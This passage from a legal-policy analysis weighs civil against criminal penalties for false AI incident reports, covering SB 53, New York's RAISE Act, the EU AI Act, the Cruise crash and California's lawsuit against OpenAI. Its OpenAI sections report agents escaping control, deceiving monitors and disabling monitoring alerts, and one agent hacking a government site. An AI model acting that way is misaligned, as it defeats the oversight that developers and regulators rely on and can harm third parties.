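The maximum penalty under Illinois's SB 315 matches New York's maximum for repeat violations. The bill's text comes largely from SB 53, so lawyers in Illinois will probably argue over the same gap between false statements and false incident reports. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should make some lies easier to find, because auditors can compare a developer's records with what it has told the public.

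The European Union's AI Act deals with omissions more directly. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a formal request. A false incident report would breach a separate duty to report relevant information about serious incidents, which carries the same maximum fine. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, that maximum is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. National authorities can impose smaller fines on companies that mislead them about other AI systems.

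| Law | Maximum civil penalty | Who can impose or seek it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | California Attorney General |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | Attorney General, district attorneys, some city and county lawyers |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | New York Attorney General |
| RAISE Act, disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
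| SB 315 | $3 million for a repeat violation | Illinois Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, misleading replies to national authorities | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, the lower) | National authorities |

The EU applies its highest fines to negligence as well as deliberate lies. That makes a case easier to prove, but a company whose engineers misread a log could face the same maximum fine as one that lied.

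### Federal crimes

None of the penalties in the table is criminal, but a developer that lies in an incident report may still commit a crime under laws that aren't specific to AI.

The best-known law against lying to a federal regulator is the false-statements statute, section 1001 of title 18 of the United States Code. It applies to anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction, if the statement is material, meaning that it could influence an official decision. It also covers false documents, and hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". The statement needn't be made under oath, and can be made over the phone. A prosecutor generally has to show that the defendant knew the statement was unlawful, but doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison.

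Section 1001 doesn't ordinarily cover a lie told only to Cal OES, a state office collecting reports that state law requires. Cal OES may forward a report to the federal government, but that probably doesn't make the developer's original statement a federal one. Courts have applied the statute to lies told to state agencies, but mostly where the agency was spending federal money or running a federal programme, and incident reporting under SB 53 involves neither.

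Whether a lie is a federal crime can therefore depend on whom the developer tells. A developer can send SB 53's 24-hour warning to any appropriate authority. If it lies to the FBI that engineers have shut down a model that is still running, it could violate section 1001, but telling a city's police department the same lie ordinarily wouldn't.

Federal reporting would remove this difference. Cal OES can let developers meet their duty through an equivalent federal standard, and a lie in a report to a federal agency would then fall under federal law. According to IRMI, New York requires developers that use a similar option to send the state a copy at the same time, so a single false report could break both federal and New York criminal law. The FRONTIER Act would also bring incident reports under section 1001 because developers would send them to the Commerce Department.

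Omissions are harder to prosecute under section 1001 than false statements, because courts generally convict someone of concealing a fact only if the law required them to disclose it. No federal law now requires AI developers to report incidents. A half-truth is riskier for a company than silence, because a prosecutor can argue that the statement itself is false.

Section 1519 of the same title makes it a crime to knowingly falsify, destroy or conceal a record with intent to impede or influence a federal investigation or "the proper administration of any matter" within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Congress passed the section in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron.

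Section 1519 applies even if no investigation is open, because it also covers records that somebody falsifies in contemplation of a federal matter. An engineer who rewrote a sandbox log because she expected the FBI to ask for it could violate it before the FBI had heard of the incident. If she rewrote the log only to mislead Cal OES, a prosecutor would have trouble proving that she intended to influence a federal matter. Federal investigators are now more likely to ask for such logs, because the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers.

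### State crimes: oaths and false filings

State prosecutors can charge perjury without a federal connection. Under section 118 of the California Penal Code, a person commits perjury by wilfully stating a material matter they know to be false, either under oath or in a declaration under penalty of perjury. The maximum sentence is four years in prison. SB 53 lists four items that an incident report must include but doesn't require an oath or such a declaration, so a lie in a report isn't perjury unless the developer adds one.

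An oath would help less with omissions. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true answer isn't perjury under the federal statute, even if the witness meant it to mislead. A company that swore only that "a technician suffered a broken wrist while using laboratory equipment" would be telling the truth. The state would need to ask a precise question, such as whether the model ignored a command before the injury, so that the company had to answer truthfully or lie.

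Section 115 of California's Penal Code fits an incident report better. The section makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office, if the office could lawfully file such a document. The prosecutor needn't prove an oath or an intent to defraud. The difficulty is that "instrument" traditionally meant a document that creates or transfers rights, such as a deed, but courts have since read it more widely. In *People v. Powers* (2004), a California appeal court applied section 115 to false fishing records that a boat operator had to file with the state.

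An incident report resembles those fishing records because the law requires it, a state agency keeps it, and officials rely on it to understand something they didn't see. A defendant could argue that a short account of an accident isn't an instrument in any ordinary sense, and a court should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The statute also refers to false instruments, not misleading ones, so prosecutors would have a weak case against a developer whose report was incomplete but accurate.

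New York's law is clearer. Under section 175.30 of its Penal Law, a person commits a misdemeanour by presenting a public office with a written instrument that they know contains false information and believe will become part of the office's records. An electronic form counts as a written instrument. Once the duty begins in January 2027, a developer's employee who knowingly blamed the broken wrist on a faulty switch would very likely commit this offence, which carries up to 364 days in jail.

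If the employee also meant to defraud the state, the offence becomes a felony under section 175.35, with up to four years in prison. Intent to obstruct a regulator's work is enough, even without a plan to cheat the state out of money. In *People v. Kase* (1981), New York's courts upheld a felony conviction on that basis against a defendant who had given false information to the state's liquor regulator. A developer that lied to stop the new office from investigating its model would be in a similar position.

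| Offence | Oath or written filing | State of mind | Would a knowingly false incident report qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal false statements (section 1001) | Neither | Knowing and wilful | No, if it went only to a state office |
| Federal false records (section 1519) | A record | Intent to influence a federal matter | Only with that intent |
| California perjury | Oath, or declaration under penalty of perjury | Knowledge that the statement is false | No, unless the developer swears to it |
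| California false filing | Written filing | Knowledge that the instrument is false | Possibly |
| New York false filing, misdemeanour | Written filing | Knowledge, and belief that the office will keep it | Very likely |
| New York false filing, felony | Written filing | The same, and intent to defraud the state | Yes, with proof of that intent |

All of these offences require someone to have known the truth. In a large company, the person who files the report may not have read the logs. If a lawyer honestly repeats what a manager told her, she hasn't lied. A prosecutor would have to trace the false statement back to someone who knew it was false and expected it to reach the state.

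None of these criminal statutes punishes a company merely for failing to file. If the developer in the example sends nothing and leaves its logs intact, it has violated SB 53 and owes a civil penalty, but it has made no false statement and falsified no record. Filing a false report would therefore carry a greater criminal risk than filing nothing.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how these laws work when a company leaves out the worst part of an incident. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

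Many Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, before the company had reported the crash to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA's rules then required a first report within a day and another after ten days. Both reports described the collision but omitted the dragging. The omission mattered to the regulator because the collision might have been unavoidable, but the car moved off again with a person underneath it because of a software fault.

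Cruise also briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles on 3 October. The department said it saw the video only until the car first stopped, and learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video instead of explaining it, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The firm found bad judgment and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but no plan by Cruise's leaders to deceive them.

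Different authorities then acted separately:

| Authority | Legal route | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Permits | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly for misrepresenting safety information |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Civil settlement | $112,500, in June 2024 |
| NHTSA | Civil consent order | $1.5 million, in September 2024, with extra reporting for at least two years |
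| US Attorney for Northern California | Criminal charge under section 1519 | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in November 2024 |

Under the deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Cruise kept to the terms, which included a safety compliance programme. Cruise therefore paid a criminal fine without a conviction, equal to the usual federal maximum for one felony by a company. The charge named only the company.

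The three payments came to about $2.1 million, which was probably a small part of what the affair cost Cruise. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country within days of losing its California permits, and several of its leaders left. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, though it also cited the high cost and the competition. California could punish Cruise quickly because the company needed the state's permission to operate, but SB 53 does not require AI developers to hold a permit that the state could withdraw.

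The federal prosecution also depended on the report going to a federal regulator. NHTSA had ordered the report, so a false one could obstruct a federal matter. A similar omission in a report sent only to Cal OES ordinarily wouldn't obstruct one.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public claim that a developer had broken SB 53 came five months before the Hugging Face breach and concerned a safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk at launch. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards its Preparedness Framework required for such models, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research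 or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework requires these safeguards only when a high cyber risk comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had tested the model, found no such autonomy and published this interpretation of the framework in the safety report that came with the release. OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous".

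The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI acknowledged to Nolan that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

The dispute raises two possible violations. If OpenAI wrongly said it was complying with its framework, SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect it. The substitute tests and the review by its internal safety group would help show it had taken the question seriously. But the exception covers only statements. A large frontier developer that fails to follow its own framework owes a penalty whatever it believed, so a court would have to decide what the framework meant.

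SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, but within 30 days of a material change it must publish the new version and a justification. If OpenAI's clarification in the safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, OpenAI had nothing more to do. If it relaxed the rule, a sentence in a report about one model may not have been enough. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, considers SB 53 a very low bar because a company may choose its own plan and change it, as long as it doesn't break the plan or lie about it.

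Nolan reports that penalties could run into the millions, but the maximum is $1 million per violation, so a larger total would require several violations. The Attorney General's office told her that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. SB 53 doesn't require the office to answer complaints from outside groups, and only the Attorney General can sue for the act's penalties. If he takes no action, the public may never find out whether he rejected the allegation or had other priorities.

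### California's investigation of OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in early September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that he already had some hold over the company because it had signed a binding agreement when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement's security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety of each model.

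Around the end of the month, Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information about the breach and the steps it had taken since, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

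On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances, which are harms to a whole community, but not SB 53. An unlawful-practices claim can draw on other statutes, but the two cited laws let the state sue without first proving that the breach was a critical safety incident, and California's emergency agency had said it wasn't one.

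Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. If the state can prove this, OpenAI would have misled the public, which is a different wrong from lying in an incident report. The Unfair Competition Law doesn't require the misleading statements to concern catastrophic risk. The complaint also describes the models as deceiving their monitors. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta said OpenAI itself reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

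OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the company's published technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards. Neither answer directly addresses whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true. Other laboratories' failures might show that the problem was hard to prevent, but they would also make a claim of constant oversight harder to believe.

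The state says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach was the most severe of them. The state disputes that and points to an agent that got into an Australian government health-statistics site in June (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

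The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a business misled. If 100,000 people had relied on a false assurance, the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant. IBTimes UK reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and wants a court to order changes in how the company works.

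Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of withholding information from the investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company hasn't answered detailed questions about the attacks. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which cites the news site CyberScoop, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow it had briefed the office several times.

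Even if the state is right about the subpoenas, giving an incomplete answer is different from lying. The state would usually ask a judge to order a full response, and a company that defies the order can be held in contempt of court. The lawsuit also lets the state seek the records through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement could end the case before the public sees that account. No court has yet ruled on any of the state's allegations.

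## Whether lying to a regulator should bring criminal penalties

The AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union punish a company for a false incident report only with fines. Any prison sentence would have to come from older statutes. California's legislature considered criminal penalties in 2024, and the argument that followed is the best guide to how a new proposal would fare.

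### SB 1047 and the fear of jail

The July 2024 text of SB 1047, from the California Legislature, required developers to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. The certification had to cover:

- the nature and magnitude of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause
- the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent them
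- how the signing officer had checked compliance, including the documents and tests reviewed

Developers also had to certify compliance within 30 days of a model's first release. The bill separately required them to report incidents within 72 hours, but that requirement didn't mention perjury, so even under this version, any penalty for a false incident report had to come from existing law.

Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter against the bill. The letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called this "categorically false". He wrote that perjury requires a deliberate lie and that an incorrect prediction about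 a model isn't one.

Wiener was right about the text, because failing to foresee a misuse isn't a knowing falsehood, and the engineers who built the model wouldn't have signed the certification.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a better argument. It accepted that perjury requires wilfulness and knowledge of the facts, but pointed out that officers would be swearing to judgments about uncertain risks. It feared that officers could be charged for leaving out a severe consequence, however unlikely.

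California law gives this worry some basis. Under section 125 of the Penal Code, an unqualified statement of something a person doesn't know to be true counts as a statement of something they know to be false. An officer who swore that a model "cannot help anyone build a biological weapon" after inconclusive tests would risk prosecution, though a prosecutor would still have to prove he acted wilfully. He could protect himself by swearing only to what the tests found and what he concluded from them, which would also be more useful to a regulator.

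Wiener dropped the perjury clause on 15 August 2024. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the bill then imposed only civil penalties for false statements to authorities. Wiener said opponents had misrepresented the clause, but that a civil penalty would deter lying well enough. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), some believed that this and his other changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

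The amendment removed less than it seemed to. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill created no new criminal liability and left false documents to existing law. Section 115 of the Penal Code might still have applied. But the same amendments limited the bill's civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, so a lie discovered before then might have carried no civil penalty under the bill itself.

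Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) argued that removing the perjury clause probably mattered little, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win convictions. It noted a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause, but also said that an intentional lie about risks this large might deserve criminal liability. Removing the clause was a concession, but Newsom still vetoed the bill the following month. SB 53 has no perjury clause.

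### Prison terms in the bills of 2026

The fear of jail for failing to anticipate misuse applies much better to some newer proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers criminally liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and "had reason to know" what their agents could do, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Under that standard, a developer could commit a crime without lying to anyone or intending harm.

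A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and set prison terms of up to 20 years for company decision-makers who recklessly violate the ban (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*). In Florida, Attorney General James Uthmeier has proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes. The penalties would include fines, a court-ordered monitor and suspension of the business (FOX 13's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*).

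These proposals would change the legal risk of reporting an incident honestly. If a break-in by an AI agent can itself be a crime, an accurate report of it may be the prosecution's best evidence. That gives the company a reason to say as little as possible, whereas a law that punishes only lies would encourage it to tell the truth.

### The case for civil penalties alone

Early incident reports are often partly wrong. In the example of the robotic arm, the technician's colleagues first blamed a faulty switch. If the company had reported that on the first day, the report would have been false but honest. An engineer who knows that a prosecutor may read her report two years later has good reason to leave out her suspicions, even though they may be what the state most needs to know.

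An employee who could face criminal charges may want a lawyer before she talks to her own company's investigators. In the United States, an individual can refuse to give evidence that might incriminate her, so a criminal inquiry can prevent investigators from learning what the people who know what the model did would otherwise tell them. Under a civil system, a regulator can accept being slightly less effective at punishing liars in exchange for more information about failures.

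Andreessen Horowitz predicted that lawyers would also make certifications longer by listing every conceivable risk, making the important ones hard to find. It cited research by Impink and colleagues showing that analysts made worse decisions once the volume of financial disclosure passed a certain level. The prediction is plausible for annual risk statements but less convincing for an incident report, which describes one event.

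Civil cases are easier to prove than criminal ones, and a regulator can often settle them without a trial, but they can still take years. In autumn 2001 FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, persuaded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to let it postpone a safety inspection, partly by giving misleading accounts of earlier ones. The following March, workers found that acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's lid. The commission proposed a $5.45 million fine in 2005, about two years before a jury first convicted an employee in 2007. A frontier developer would have replaced its models several times before either the civil or the criminal case ended.

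### The case for criminal penalties

Supporters of criminal penalties first point to the size of the fines. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.005% of revenue. A fine of 3%, the percentage in the EU's AI Act, would be $600 million. SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the first fine could have reached $10 million.

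Economists compare such penalties by their expected size, which is the amount multiplied by the probability of being caught. Gary Becker explained the reasoning in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light, which is a rough guide to the probability.

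Suppose an honest report would delay a company's launch by a week and cost it $30 million in profit, and a false report would avoid the delay.

| Maximum fine | Expected fine if the chance of detection is one in three | Expected fine if it is 3% | Chance of detection needed to outweigh $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $333,000 | $30,000 | None is high enough |
| $600 million (3% of revenue) | $200 million | $18 million | 5% |

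If the maximum fine is $1 million, lying is profitable even if the state always finds out. The larger fine easily deters the lie if the chance of detection is one in three, but not if it is 3%. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, the possibility of several violations, and lost business, which probably cost Cruise more than its fines did.

This arithmetic supports larger fines, which can be civil. The separate argument for criminal penalties is that the person who decides to lie usually doesn't pay the company's fine. If an executive stands to receive $3 million in shares when a model launches, a fine that falls on shareholders does little to deter her. She may lose her job, but a company that benefited from the lie has little reason to dismiss her before the lie becomes public. She would have to serve a prison sentence herself, even if the company reimbursed many of her legal costs.

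Civil law can also penalize individuals. The SEC can fine executives and ask a court to bar them from running listed companies. A state could similarly fine the person responsible for a false report and forbid the company to reimburse her. None of the current AI laws does this.

There is also a moral argument for criminal penalties, since lying about what a log shows is worse than misreading it. A developer that reads the log correctly and reports something else has deprived the state of its chance to respond. If the lie and the mistake bring the same civil fine, the law treats deceiving the regulator as a business expense. Criminal law already distinguishes the two by requiring proof that the developer knew its statement was false, which is why Andreessen Horowitz's objection is much stronger against sworn predictions than against sworn facts.

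### Research on certainty and severity

Criminologists mostly find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences prevents much crime, and stronger evidence that making arrest more likely does. Most of that research concerns offences such as burglary and assault. Executives plan further ahead and have more to lose, so even a small risk of prison may deter them more.

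There is less research on companies. *What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, combined the results of earlier studies. New laws or punishments alone had little consistent effect, but combinations of measures deterred offences, and regular inspections seemed to help. This suggests that adding a prison term to California's present system would achieve little while Cal OES cannot check a report against the developer's logs.

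### What happened when executives had to certify accounts

The closest precedent for SB 1047's certification is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US accounting law of 2002. It requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to personally certify their companies' financial reports. An executive who certifies a report knowing it doesn't meet the act's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the certification is wilful.

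Investors' first reaction was mixed. In summer 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007) that investors did not react to the certifications. In a 2006 study of bank holding companies, Beverly Hirtle found that share prices rose when executives certified, perhaps because outsiders find banks' accounts hard to judge. If so, certification might be more useful for AI developers than for most companies, because AI developers are at least as hard for outsiders to judge as banks.

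Companies' behaviour changed more clearly. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) found that after the act companies manipulated their profits less through accounting estimates but more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a target. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of certification from the effects of the act's other reforms or the scandals that prompted it. Still, an AI developer could respond similarly, by keeping its reports truthful but reviewing fewer logs so that it has less to report.

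For more than 20 years, executives of listed companies have risked prison if they certify false accounts, and the companies still file them, so criminal liability needn't stop people from reporting. But accountants have detailed rules and independent auditors to rely on. An officer certifying that a model poses little catastrophic risk has neither, at least until Illinois's audits begin in 2028.

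### How prosecutions end

Once federal prosecutors charge someone, they usually win. The Pew Research Center calculated that in the 2022 fiscal year about 90% of federal defendants pleaded guilty and fewer than 1% were acquitted. These figures cover every kind of crime, and prosecutors choose cases they expect to win. In corporate cases, how often prosecutors charge individuals is more telling than how often they win. Brandon Garrett's *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) examined 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which federal prosecutors spared a company a conviction, and found that they had charged individual employees in only about a third of the cases.

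Four well-known cases involved false accounts or misleading statements to a regulator:

| Company | Alleged deception | What happened to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| HealthSouth | Inflated accounts that the chief executive had certified | A jury acquitted chief executive Richard Scrushy in 2005, although five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty |
| FirstEnergy | Misleading accounts of reactor inspections | Juries convicted two engineers, who received probation, and acquitted a consultant |
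| Volkswagen | Concealment of software that cheated emissions tests | Manager Oliver Schmidt pleaded guilty and received seven years in prison in 2017 |
| Boeing | Misleading aviation officials about the 737 MAX's flight-control software | A jury acquitted the test pilot Mark Forkner in 2022 |

Famous cases aren't a fair sample, but they show how hard it can be to hold senior managers criminally responsible for what their companies tell regulators. Scrushy was the first chief executive tried under the certification law, and his signature didn't convince the jury that he knew about the fraud. In the FirstEnergy and Boeing cases, the defendants ranked well below the people who ran the companies. A criminal law on AI reports could punish the engineer who drafted a report but not the executive who wanted it vague. Supporters of prosecution therefore need a way to connect senior managers to what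 the report says.

### Designs between the two positions

A legislature could limit the crime to knowingly making a false statement of fact in an incident report. The offence could cover only matters such as the date, the injuries, whether the model ignored a command, and when engineers learned of the incident. Estimates of future risk would stay under civil law. A company that blamed a faulty switch in good faith on the first day would not be committing a crime, but it would be if it repeated that explanation after reading logs that contradicted it. The offence would do little about omissions unless the reporting form included precise questions.

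California lets developers amend a report but doesn't promise them anything for doing so. Federal perjury law offers a model. A witness who admits a lie during the same proceeding can sometimes escape prosecution, provided that the lie hasn't substantially affected the proceeding and doesn't already seem likely to be exposed. A similar rule for AI reports would need both conditions. Otherwise, a developer could lie, wait to see whether anyone noticed, and correct the report only if someone did.

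The US Environmental Protection Agency has for years waived much of the penalty for companies that find their own violations, disclose them within 21 days and fix them promptly. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) found that companies that had reported themselves went on to comply better. Those companies may already have been more conscientious, so the finding doesn't show that waiving penalties makes dishonest companies honest.

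Requiring a named executive to certify incident reports personally would address the problem of lawyers filing them without having seen the logs. SB 1047 would have required the signing officer to describe what he had reviewed, so an officer who claimed to have read logs he had never opened would have told a provable lie. Because facts are uncertain in the first days after an incident, the signature would fit better on a final report than on a 72-hour notice.

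The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the lead evaluator at a licensed assessment firm to certify that the firm's report is accurate and omits nothing material. It would not require anyone at the developer to sign an incident report. The only prison term in the bill itself, up to ten years, is for wilfully violating an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. Knowingly false statements in the reports that accompany a new model would bring civil penalties.

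A signed certification is useful mainly because it identifies who is responsible. Certification shouldn't rest on the idea that signing by itself makes people honest. A widely cited 2012 experiment seemed to show that people lied less on forms they signed at the top, but the journal retracted the paper in 2021 because of fabricated data.

**Limits on using reports as evidence.** American railways must report their accidents to the federal government, and the law bars the use of those reports in lawsuits for damages over the accidents. A similar rule for AI could stop prosecutors and injured parties from using a report to prove the incident itself, while still allowing its use to prove that the report was false. Prosecutors and injured parties could use logs and witnesses to prove the incident instead. This protection would matter much more if Congress passed the Hawley–Murphy bill.

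The protection would be a policy choice, because the US Constitution requires little of it. Companies have no right against self-incrimination. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court also let California require drivers to stop after an accident and identify themselves, even though the state had not promised not to use that information against them. A detailed account of what a particular engineer did is more incriminating than a name, so an individual might still be able to refuse to give such an account.

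### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree partly about facts that nobody has yet measured, such as how often developers knowingly lie. Starting in 2028, Illinois's auditors could find out by comparing a sample of incident reports with the original logs. If they find errors but almost no deliberate falsehoods, better forms and civil fines should be enough. If a company that has already paid a large fine lies again, the case for prosecuting individuals becomes much stronger.

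The other unknown is how much the threat of prosecution silences people. New York will provide a partial test from January 2027, when its law on false filings will very likely start to cover incident reports. Researchers could compare each developer's reports to California before and after that date, checking whether they become later or vaguer and whether staff refuse interviews more often. This would be more informative than comparing New York's reports with California's, since developers will probably send both states nearly the same text. With so few developers and perhaps no reports at all in 2026, an answer could take years. Asking the engineers who drafted the reports what their lawyers took out might provide one sooner.
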